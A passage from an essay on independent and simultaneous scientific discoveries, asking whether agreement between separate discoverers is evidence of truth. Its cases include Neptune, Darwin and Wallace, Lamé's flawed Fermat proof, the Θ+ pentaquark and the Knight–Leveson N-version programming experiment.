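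In their model, researchers work in isolation and proofs arrive at random, like buses without a timetable. A proof is as likely in one month as in any other, however long people have been trying and however many proofs have already arrived. Mathematicians call this a *Poisson process*. Once somebody has found the first proof, news of it takes a time *u* to spread, and a second proof counts as separate work only if it arrives within that time. If the other researchers would produce λ proofs on average in a period *T*, the probability of a second proof in the window is

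1 − e^(−λu/T)

where e is about 2.718. Lipton and Regan take a window of three months and suppose that the others would produce half a proof, on average, in ten years. Then λu/T is 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.0125, and the probability is about 1.2%, or one in eighty.

They also made a rough estimate for prominent theorems in general. Five problems that two people had solved separately had stayed open for between 6 and 53 years, with an average of about 25. That gives roughly a 1 in 25 chance that two separate solutions would come within a year of each other. Lipton was still puzzled, because such coincidences seemed more common than that among the big results in the fields he knew best.

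One reason may be that the model assumes a theorem never becomes easier to prove. In the comments, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called this assumption obviously wrong, because problems that look hopeless often become approachable when other results provide better tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, which became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work, although only one person went on to prove it.

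Suppose two explanations for the timing of proofs seem equally likely. In the first, proofs arrive at a steady average rate of one every 25 years. In the second, the problem is hopeless for 25 years until somebody publishes a new tool, and the other researchers would then produce one proof a year on average. The chance of a second proof within a year of the first is 4% under the first explanation and 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, under the second. Two proofs within a year would therefore raise the probability that a new tool triggered them from 50% to 94%. So the close timing that rules out copying is also evidence of a common source.

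In 1984 the editors of a mathematics journal received four announcements, within a few days, of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart. Another reader of the blog quoted the editors' note, in which they accepted that the four groups had worked completely independently, although Vaughan Jones's work had inspired them all. The editors published a single paper under all six authors' names, and mathematicians now call the polynomial HOMFLY, after the six initials. The same reader thought people could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s.

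Jones's work explains why the discoveries came at about the same time, but it doesn't weaken the result. It gave the four groups an idea of where to look, but they still had to prove that their polynomial stays the same however someone twists or stretches the knot. A shared starting point is a bigger problem when the result depends on its being true, as it would if four theorists had all explained the same faulty measurement.

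Differences between two discoverers' work can be better evidence that they worked separately than dates are. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin each discovered what are now called NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. They used different definitions, terms and examples, which would be surprising if either had copied the other.

### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

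Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did. Their discoveries look simultaneous because the theory became public in 1858, when a scientific society in London heard papers by both men at the same meeting. News of Darwin's theory had plenty of time to reach Wallace, but their work was separate because Darwin had not published it.

Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), which argued that the human population grows faster than the food supply unless something such as famine or disease checks it. Darwin recalled in his autobiography reading Malthus in October 1838 and seeing that favourable variations would tend to survive in such a struggle for existence. Wallace recalled thinking of Malthus during an attack of fever in the Malay Archipelago in 1858, years after reading him.

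Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus, but that can't be the whole explanation for their agreement. His book had been in print for forty years before Darwin read it, and many other people had read it without arriving at natural selection. Darwin and Wallace had also both collected animals and plants in distant countries and seen how species differ from place to place.

Natural selection depends on only part of what Malthus wrote. It requires that living things produce more offspring than can survive, that offspring vary, and that they inherit some of the variations. Only the first requirement comes from Malthus. The theory doesn't need his more doubtful claim that food production can grow only by steady additions while population keeps doubling. If a pair of birds raised four young a year, and all of them survived and bred at the same rate, there would be more than 100,000 birds after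 ten years. Anyone can see that bird populations don't grow this fast.

The part of Malthus that the theory of natural selection needs is sound, and people can check it without relying on him, so his influence on both Darwin and Wallace does little to weaken the case for the theory. But because he influenced both, their agreement adds no evidence for that part. They had partly different evidence for the rest of the theory. Darwin emphasized what breeders had done with domestic animals, while Wallace argued in 1858 that domestic animals are a poor guide to wild ones.

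### Where Neptune was, and how far away

Adams and Le Verrier agreed on one correct result and one incorrect one. By the mid-1840s Uranus was more than two minutes of arc, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, from the position predicted in the tables. Each man used this error to work out the position of an unseen planet further out.

Adams and Le Verrier worked independently but with essentially the same techniques, according to Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (*The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, 2024). Kent (*The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*, 2011) reports that both relied on the same textbook, by Philippe de Pontécoulant, for the theory of how planets disturb one another's orbits. Both also used the *Titius–Bode rule*, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun.

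The rule gives each planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance. It starts with 0.4 for Mercury and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for Venus, then doubles the added part at each step. This gives 19.6 for Uranus, close to the true 19.2, and 38.8 for the next planet. Nobody had a good explanation for the pattern, but it had worked as far out as Uranus. In his own account, reprinted in MacTutor's *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*, Adams wrote that he had to start by assuming some distance, and that the rule made twice the distance of Uranus seem probable. Le Verrier started with the same assumption.

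The table compares their predictions with the real planet. The longitudes give the planet's direction as seen from the Sun on the day it was discovered, and come from *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016). The other figures come from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, and is zero for a circle.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
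|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 325°58′ | 328°41′ | 326°57′ |
| Average distance from the Sun | 36 AU | 37 AU | 30 AU |
| Eccentricity | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Adams's longitude is from a note he is supposed to have left at Greenwich in 1845, and his other figures are from a revised solution he published after the discovery.

Adams's and Le Verrier's predicted longitudes for Neptune are less than three degrees apart, and each is within two degrees of the planet's actual longitude. Two directions picked at random would be that close about once in sixty tries. Their agreement on distance is not evidence that the distance was right, because both men assumed it at the start. They would have begun with about 38 AU whether Neptune was at 30 AU or at 45.

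Le Verrier and Adams both later departed from the rule to some extent. Le Verrier's final orbit had an average distance of 36 AU. Adams reduced his figure by a thirtieth, found that the theory fitted recent observations better, and inferred that the true distance was smaller still. The observations of Uranus were therefore a check on the shared assumption, and Adams was correcting it in the right direction when Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet in Berlin in September 1846.

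The predicted direction could be right even though the distance was wrong, because the two depend on different features of Uranus's motion. A planet ahead of Uranus pulls it forward, and one behind pulls it back. Uranus overtook Neptune in the early 1820s, and the change from a forward to a backward pull showed roughly which direction the unseen planet was in at that time, regardless of its distance.

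Errors in Neptune's predicted mass and distance also partly cancelled, because a heavy planet far away can pull Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Batygin and colleagues point out that the pull depends on the mass divided by the square of the distance, and that the predictions were more accurate for this ratio than for the mass. By their rounded figures, Le Verrier's ratio was about 1.5 times the true one and Adams's about 1.9 times, while the masses they predicted were 2.1 and 2.9 times Neptune's.

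The elongated orbits helped too. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) lists the details of Le Verrier's orbit, from which one can calculate that he placed the planet about 33 AU from the Sun in 1846. His predicted planet was then on the nearer part of its orbit and moving faster than average, which made up for some of the error in distance. This effect was temporary, and according to the European Space Agency's calendar entry *23 September* (2004), astronomers searching a few years earlier or later would not have found Neptune anywhere near the predicted place.

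In 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery of Neptune "a happy accident". He had found that its orbit lay outside the limits Le Verrier had set, and concluded that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had predicted. According to Kent, Adams thought that Peirce misunderstood how planets disturb one another, and the German mathematician Carl Jacobi called his claim monstrous, but the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, acknowledged that the American work had proved Le Verrier's orbit wrong. Peirce was right about the orbit but wrong to call the discovery an accident, because the motion of Uranus did contain the information Le Verrier used to work out Neptune's direction. There was some luck, though, in how soon Galle looked for the planet.

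Adams's independence is also harder to establish than most accounts suggest. Krajnović reports that the note at Greenwich is dated only "October 1845", in different handwriting from the rest, and that Adams may have written it much later. Adams published nothing about his prediction until after the discovery. But MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* says that Airy wrote to Adams on 5 November 1845 to ask whether the new planet also explained the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun. Airy could hardly have asked this unless Adams had already told him about a planet, and Le Verrier did not publish a position until the following June. The letter is good evidence that Adams had the idea independently, but it does not establish which longitude he had given.

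The longitudes also match so well partly because historians compare Le Verrier's figure with the best of Adams's. Adams's other predictions were much worse, and together they covered more than 20 degrees. Sources even disagree about how close the best match was. MacTutor's *Adams RAS* puts the gap between Adams's first result and Le Verrier's of June 1846 at one degree, but Krajnović's figures for the same two predictions differ by about four. Still, according to MacTutor, Airy had noticed the resemblance by late June, before anybody knew where Neptune was.

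Both men also assumed that Newton's law of gravitation holds at the distance of Uranus. Some astronomers had doubted this, but Adams wrote that the law was too well established to give up until every other explanation had failed. If the law had failed there, both men would probably have predicted a planet that did not exist, and their agreement on its position could not have revealed the mistake. Only the sighting in Berlin could show that the planet existed. Le Verrier later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's motion to another unseen planet, called Vulcan. This time the law was at fault, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the motion without a new planet.

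### Communities that lost contact

If nature and sound reasoning alone determined what people discover, two groups of scientists who lost contact should keep finding the same things. In *How common is independent discovery* (New Things Under the Sun), the economist Matt Clancy discusses two periods when politics separated scientists, after 1914 and during the Cold War. In both, the two sides' research diverged.

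Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers, which began in the First World War and continued until 1926 because Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach the Harvard library before the war and about 500 by 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

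The economists then examined papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to work from home. Scientists probably had not seen the newer enemy papers, rather than refusing to cite them, because citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way.

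Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles to find out whether the two sides were still working on similar things. They used a program that learns which words tend to occur together, so it can count a title about manifolds as similar to one about topology. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from the author's own country, from friendly countries and from enemy countries. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to papers from home, and this gap did not close until 1930. Similarity to papers from friendly countries did not change significantly.

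War work could have caused some of this, for example if chemists on each side had developed different weapons. But the result hardly changed when the economists left out chemistry, and papers from neutral countries showed no such drift. The economists concluded that the loss of contact was at least part of the cause.

Soviet mathematics stayed separate from Western mathematics for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet mathematicians began to publish almost exclusively in Soviet journals, and in Russian, after a 1936 political campaign against Nikolai Luzin, whom the authorities accused of saving his best work for foreign journals. For much of the period, officials opened foreign mail, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad.

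By the late 1980s, American and Soviet mathematicians had very different specialities. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics the ratio was only 0.06. Borjas and Doran attribute the differences mainly to history. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school that attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed ideas about the topology of manifolds that Soviet mathematicians never replicated. Money mattered too. One American mathematician also thought that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant handling sensitive data.

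When contact resumed around 1990, each side had something the other lacked. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had spent twenty years asking everyone in America who might know how to solve a problem before a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even the share that went to Soviet papers from before 1990 was about 40% higher than the earlier trend predicted, so Americans had probably been missing work that was useful to them.

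Both studies support Galton's view that people make the same discoveries partly because the same ideas reach them. They count against the claim that discoveries are inevitable, at least over a few decades. They are much weaker evidence on whether simultaneous discoveries are correct, because they measure which subjects people chose, not whether people who worked on the same subject reached the same answer. Scientists may come to the same question through shared journals and conferences and still answer it independently.

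Isolation does make agreement more valuable as evidence. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had detected a new radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960. Borjas and Doran cite this as an example of how little Soviet work Americans read. The Americans evidently had not heard of the Soviet finding, so theirs was a rediscovery. The two teams had also used different spacecraft, so a faulty detector on a Soviet rocket could not have produced a signal on an American satellite.

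Clancy notes that neither separation was complete, and he thinks the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain or occurred to people on both sides. To find out, he suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never became known abroad and counting how many had a similar discovery in the West.

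## Errors that several people made separately

The third premise of the collective-confirmation argument is that people who err independently seldom make the same error. This follows from arithmetic when there are many possible mistakes. But people who work separately don't always err independently, and when they don't, the same mistake can turn up repeatedly. Merton conceded that separate people had sometimes reached the same error, though he named no cases. One example is the orbits that Adams and Le Verrier calculated for Neptune, which were wrong in nearly the same way. In 2018 Jeffrey Seeman, a chemist who also writes about the history of chemistry, sorted such cases into types.

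### Seeman's five types of multiple error

Seeman called his subject *multiple simultaneous independent errors*, a term modeled on Merton's "multiples". He used "error" loosely and conceded that it might be a poor choice. Each of his five types has an example from chemistry.

One type is misreading experimental or computational results. In 1951 Thomas Kealy and Peter Pauson described a compound of iron and two five-sided carbon rings, now called ferrocene, and drew the iron atom attached to one carbon in each ring. Other chemists soon showed that the iron is sandwiched between the rings. Seeman and Stuart Cantrill (2016), in *Wrong but seminal*, compare the chemists who descend on such published mistakes to vultures. A mistake like this becomes a multiple if two teams infer the same wrong structure from their own samples.

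Scientists can also misjudge the value of somebody else's result. Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber both rejected Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases cling to solid surfaces. The theory required forces between molecules that physics could not explain until quantum mechanics was developed.

The other types are expecting an experiment to succeed when it cannot, overlooking earlier work, and failing because nobody has yet thought of the concept needed. For centuries, alchemists expected to turn lead into gold by chemical means. Chemists long credited a 1925 paper by James Armit and Robert Robinson with the idea that benzene owes its stability to a group of six electrons, although Ernest Crocker had published it in 1922. And chemists could not explain why heat and light close the same chain of carbon atoms into rings with different geometries until 1965, when Robert Woodward and Roald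 Hoffmann published an explanation based on the symmetry of the electrons' orbitals.

Seeman connected multiple errors to multiple discoveries through what he called *selective pessimistic induction*. In philosophy, *pessimistic induction* is the argument that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's theories probably will too. The selective version is best read as a claim about only some of today's results. If it is right, some of the multiple discoveries that historians now list will turn out to be multiple errors. This has already happened to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Ogburn and Thomas listed as a multiple discovery in 1922. We cannot tell from the induction which entries will go next, or how many.

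The errors Seeman discusses are independent in that people made them in separate work, but few are independent in the stricter sense that the collective-confirmation argument requires. Seeman distinguished *causal* errors, which trace directly to earlier knowledge, from *acausal* ones, which involve an identifiable leap beyond it. When several people make the same causal error, it almost always has a common source. Einstein and Haber, for example, judged Polanyi's theory by the same physics.

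Errors from a missing concept are the clearest case of dependence, because everyone lacks the concept. If nobody has yet thought of the right answer, any agreement will be on a wrong one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases an argument against trusting current theories on such missing concepts, and Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends it as a deeper challenge than the ordinary pessimistic induction.

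### Lamé, Cauchy and unique factorisation

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Proving it for n = 4 and every odd prime proves it for all n greater than 2. Gabriel Lamé proved it for n = 7 in 1839, and on 1 March 1847 he told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he could prove it for every n.

Lamé used a complex number r whose nth power is 1. With its help, the left side of the equation splits into n factors when n is odd:

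xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y) … (x + rⁿ⁻¹y)

The product of these factors is zⁿ. Lamé wanted to conclude that if no two of them have a common divisor, each must be an nth power. He hoped to use this to derive a smaller solution of the same equation, then an even smaller one, and so on forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

Ordinary whole numbers do behave this way. For example, 4 and 9 have no common divisor other than 1 and their product, 36, is a square, so each must be a square. This is because a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, apart from their order. The primes in 36 come in pairs, and since 4 and 9 share no primes, both primes in each pair must be factors of the same number.

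Other number systems can lack this property, called *unique factorisation*. One such system is the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* gives the example of 6, which equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Lamé's step also fails for these numbers. The product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) is 9, the square of 3. The two factors have no common divisor except 1 and −1, yet neither is a square.

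Lamé's numbers, which are built from r, have unique factorisation for every prime n up to 19 but not for n = 23, so anyone who tried small cases would have found nothing wrong.

Lamé credited the idea of using complex numbers to Joseph Liouville, who spoke next. According to MathPages' *Kummer's Objection*, Liouville replied that the idea was not new and that Lamé had no right to assume unique factorisation for these numbers. Augustin-Louis Cauchy then supported Lamé, and said he had already told the Academy of his own idea that might prove the theorem. According to MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem*, Pierre Wantzel claimed on 15 March to have proved unique factorisation. His argument was correct for n = 2, 3 and 4, and he thought it easily extended to larger n. Lamé and Cauchy went on presenting sketches of their proofs into May.

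On 24 May Liouville read the Academy a letter from Ernst Kummer in Breslau. Kummer wrote that unique factorisation "does not generally hold true" for such numbers (English translation in the University of Oxford's *The Quest for Fermat's Last Theorem*), but that he had rescued it by introducing what he called ideal complex numbers. He enclosed a paper from 1844 that already showed the failure. Liouville remarked that this paper did not seem to have been known in France.

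Lamé and Cauchy did not work strictly separately, since they heard each other's reports at meetings. But Cauchy had his own approach before Lamé spoke, and other people made similar mistakes at other times. Leonhard Euler's proof for n = 3, published in 1770, went wrong because he treated numbers of the form a + b√−3 as if they behaved like whole numbers. Lemmermeyer (2011) recounts in *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* that Kummer's own first article on the subject contained a false result that implied unique factorisation, and that he withdrew the manuscript. An older story that Kummer made the mistake while trying to prove Fermat's theorem is probably untrue.

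All of these people had learned arithmetic with whole numbers, where unique factorisation is so familiar that it hardly looks like an assumption, so their agreement was no evidence that it holds elsewhere. However, Carl Jacobi, Gustav Dirichlet and Gotthold Eisenstein were not surprised when Kummer withdrew his manuscript, and Lemmermeyer infers that all three already knew that unique factorisation could fail. He asks why none of them had said so publicly. Liouville, whose training was much like Lamé's, saw the gap immediately and wrote to Dirichlet that same month to ask what he knew.

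According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, Lamé later wrote to a colleague in Berlin that things would have gone differently "if only you had been here in Paris", or if he had been in Berlin. Closer contact would have made the mathematicians' work less separate, but it would also have prevented the mistake.

Fermat's Last Theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. An onlooker in 1847 could have correctly inferred from Cauchy's support that the theorem was true, but would have been wrong to infer that the proof was sound. Kummer's repaired method was sound but incomplete, proving the theorem for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

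### The pentaquark of 2003

Protons and neutrons contain three quarks each. The theory of the strong force also allows a *pentaquark*, with four quarks and an antiquark. In 1997 the physicists Dmitry Diakonov, Victor Petrov and Maxim Polyakov predicted a light one, now called the Θ⁺ (theta-plus), with a mass of about 1,530 MeV, roughly 1.6 times that of a proton. It would decay almost at once, so experimenters look for it by calculating the mass of whatever produced the particles they detect and plotting how often each mass occurs. A real particle appears as a peak above a smooth background.

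Praszałowicz, who made a similar prediction in 1987 and still believes the Θ+ exists, tells the story in *Odyssey of the elusive Θ+* (2024). In the autumn of 2002 LEPS, a group at the SPring-8 laboratory in Japan, presented a peak at 1,540 MeV. The peak came from photons striking carbon nuclei in a piece of plastic that happened to be behind the intended target. In December the DIANA group in Moscow reported a peak at 1,539 MeV in old photographs of particle tracks in liquid xenon.

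LEPS gave its peak a significance of 4.6 standard deviations, meaning that random fluctuations in the background would produce a peak that large about once in half a million tries. DIANA's figure was 4.4. By 2005, according to Kenneth Hicks's review *Experimental Search for Pentaquarks*, ten experiments had claimed positive evidence. They used different beams, targets and detectors, and nine of the ten masses were within about 20 MeV of one another. This would have been an extremely unlikely coincidence if all ten peaks had been independent fluctuations.

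However, the experiments were not ten separate discoveries. Diakonov had spent years urging experimental groups to look for the particle, and Praszałowicz credits most of the searches to his efforts. The first two groups therefore shared a prediction of the particle's mass, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than it would have been if neither had known what to expect.

The later groups also had the announcements from LEPS and DIANA. Kubarovsky and Stoler (*Status of Pentaquark Search at Jlab*, 2004) write that groups analysing data they already had immediately followed with positive signals. Jefferson Lab (2005) gives the example of SAPHIR, a group in Bonn, which found its peak in data from 1997 and 1998. Nobody had reported a Θ⁺ from those data before other groups announced one. The Particle Data Group (2004), which publishes the standard tables of particles, noted that several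 groups had searched near the predicted mass and succeeded, but that searches of other fairly extensive published data had found nothing.

The signals were weak, so physicists had to discard many events to make them visible. A group that knows where the peak should be can unintentionally strengthen it by its choice of which events to discard. In a talk in June 2005, Hicks pointed out that some experiments had selected particles by angle in ways that could distort the graph, and that in many the shape of the background was not well known. The stated significances are valid only if the analysts knew the background and chose their selection rules in advance.

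Suppose fifty groups look through old data for a particle that does not exist. Each has a 10% chance of finding what looks like a peak at the right mass, through a random fluctuation and a lucky choice of analysis rules. About five groups will find one. If they publish promptly and the other 45 decide they have nothing worth reporting, readers will see five confirmations and no failures.

Groups with more data soon reported finding nothing. Longo, Burnstein and colleagues, in *High Statistics Search for the Θ+(1.54) Pentaquark State*, examined 106,000 candidate events from an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago and saw no peak. CLAS, a group at Jefferson Lab in Virginia that had reported the particle in 2003, ran new experiments designed for the search and by 2006 had found no peak in either hydrogen or deuterium. Ahn (2025), in *Light Pentaquark Searches with Hadron Beams*, puts the increase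 in data at about a hundredfold.

The Particle Data Group gave the Θ⁺ three stars in 2004 and two in 2005. It dropped the particle from its summary tables in 2007 and stopped listing it in 2008. But LEPS and DIANA both stand by their results, and Ahn still calls the particle controversial. Null results mostly limit how often a reaction produces the Θ⁺, which is not quite the same as showing that it does not exist. In 2006, for instance, the Belle group in Japan concluded that if the particle exists, its width must be below 0.64 MeV. DIANA's own estimate of 0.36 MeV is within that limit.

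*Feasibility study of the K+d → K0pp reaction for the "Θ+" pentaquark* (2019) calls the particle "most unlikely to exist" but proposes one more experiment to settle the matter. LEPS's successor began collecting data at the end of 2022, and Jefferson Lab scheduled a 2026 search using a beam of kaons, the particles that would combine with a neutron or proton to form the Θ⁺. The doubts concern only this light pentaquark, and physicists at CERN have since found heavier ones that contain charm quarks.

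### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The most direct test of the third premise comes from computer science, where researchers can have many people solve the same problem separately and then check every answer. In the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed *N-version programming* for systems that must not fail. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input.

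John Knight and Nancy Leveson thought that people who solve a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone. They tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and described the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from every program.

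Knight and Leveson then ran the students' 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. The number expected if the programs failed independently can be calculated from each program's failure rate.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
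|---|---|---|
| Two | 551 | 126 |
| Three | 343 | 0.5 |
| Four or more | 361 | 0.001 |

On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times in the million runs, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs too. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. The programmers were at opposite ends of the country, so copying or a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation.

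Some student programmers made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

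Programs also failed together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and different programs mishandled them for different reasons. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble. The researchers also suggested that testing might catch the careless slips peculiar to one person and leave behind the subtle errors that many people make.

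Avižienis and his former students objected strongly, arguing that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly because it relied on classroom programmers, a small problem, loose rules for keeping people apart and too little testing. In their own later experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that what matters is how often programs fail together, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested this. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ.

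The criticism that the students' programs were poor is weak, since the programs failed on average on only 0.07% of inputs. The average was 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The objection about scale is stronger, because programs of a few hundred lines may not be typical of large systems. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs.

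A NASA-led repeat of the experiment did more to settle the dispute than the arguments did. Researchers at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification, and the failures were again not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part and co-wrote the published account, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

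Agreement between programs still had some value. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the improvement. That matters for aircraft, where regulators look for failure rates of around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at that level and that nobody is justified in assuming it.

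### What makes errors coincide

People who work separately can still make the same mistake if part of the problem is hard. Suppose that half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, with a 10% error rate, and half are hard, with a 70% error rate, so that solvers are wrong 40% of the time on average. If two solvers work separately and agree, they are right 99% of the time on easy questions (0.81 ÷ 0.82) but only 16% of the time on hard ones (0.09 ÷ 0.58). On a hard question, their agreement is therefore evidence that the answer is wrong.

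Agreement on a hard question is better evidence when the people who get it wrong give different answers. Suppose each solver is right 30% of the time and errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Two solvers who agree are then right 65% of the time. Agreement is most misleading when a problem is hard because one particular wrong answer looks right, as with the cosine shortcut.

A shared assumption can mislead people even when no step is difficult. Lamé's reasoning after his first line was routine for its time, and more mathematicians following the same route would only have repeated the error. Liouville and Kummer exposed it by examining the assumption separately. Liouville asked whether it was true, and Kummer worked out cases. A historian can therefore ask whether any of the discoverers or their critics had reason to test what the others took for granted.

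After a peak is announced at 1,540 MeV, people who have heard about it will look there, stop looking when they find it, and look harder when they do not. A historian should therefore count only the reports from people who had not heard the announcement. For the Θ⁺, that leaves at most two of the ten reports, both from groups that were following the same prediction.

Later reports are still evidence, but positive and negative ones differ in weight. Suppose that a group that expects a peak will find one 90% of the time if the particle is real and 30% of the time if it is not. A report of a peak then triples the odds that the particle exists (0.9 ÷ 0.3), while a report of no peak divides them by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1). On these figures, one failure to find the particle outweighs one success, and two successes only slightly outweigh one failure. CLAS's failure deserved even more weight, because the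 group had far more data the second time and was contradicting its own published claim.

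## How common multiples are, and which ones are remembered

The Θ⁺ pentaquark is not in today's standard tables of particles, so a historian who compiled discoveries from them would miss it. If the particle had been real, the ten reports of it would probably be a textbook example of simultaneous discovery.

The fourth premise of the collective-confirmation argument is that nobody chose a case because scientists later accepted the result. People who compile lists of famous multiples can hardly avoid violating it.

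### What the famous lists leave out

Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and invention, which tend to leave out errors that several people made independently. Once somebody corrects such an error, later authors stop citing the papers that contained it, and those who remember it often attribute it to one person. A true result that two people found is easier to trace, because they or their friends often quarrelled over who was first and left letters, pamphlets and court records.

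How much this matters depends on how much more likely compilers were to include a true multiple than a false one, which nobody knows. Suppose a list contains 147 true multiples and one false one. If the compilers were 25 times as likely to include a true multiple as a false one, there were 25 false multiples for every 147 true ones, and about 85% of all multiples were true (147 ÷ 172). If they were 100 times as likely, the same list would mean that about 60% were true (147 ÷ 247).

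The lists are no better as evidence of how common multiples are. Clancy points out in New Things Under the Sun that the compilers did not survey all ideas, so their anecdotes show only that several people can have the same idea. The lists also miss rivals who, as Merton pointed out, stop work when they hear that someone else has made the discovery.

### Counting from a complete set

A proper count of multiples has to start from a whole population of projects. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed one in the spring of 1966 by sending a questionnaire to a random sample of mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities with graduate programmes. He telephoned those who did not reply, and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Hong and Walsh's *For Money or Glory?* (2008), 1,947 people answered, or 89% of those he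 approached.

Of the scientists Hagstrom surveyed, 63% said that another scientist had published one of their discoveries before they did at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were that somebody would anticipate their current research, and 1.2% answered that somebody already had. Clancy reasons that people are on average halfway through a project when a survey reaches them, so the risk over a whole project is about twice as high, or roughly 2.5%.

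The career figure fits this only loosely. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about forty projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one. That is a lot for people who were mostly still working, so they may have counted looser overlaps when recalling their careers. A 1998 survey repeated the question about current research, but Hong and Walsh combined those who had already lost out with those who were very concerned, so their comparison does not give a second estimate.

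Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have left a better record. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to find races, in which two or more teams had deposited the same or a closely related protein before any of them could see a rival's structure. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%.

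Hill and Stein put the chance that a project would lose such a race at 2.9%. Clancy gives this as the share of proteins that more than one team discovered, but it is a figure for projects. It is probably too low as a measure of simultaneous discovery, because Hill and Stein left out near-ties and counted only rivals who had finished their work. But they also treated proteins as the same when their sequences were only 50% similar, so some of the rivals had not solved quite the same problem.

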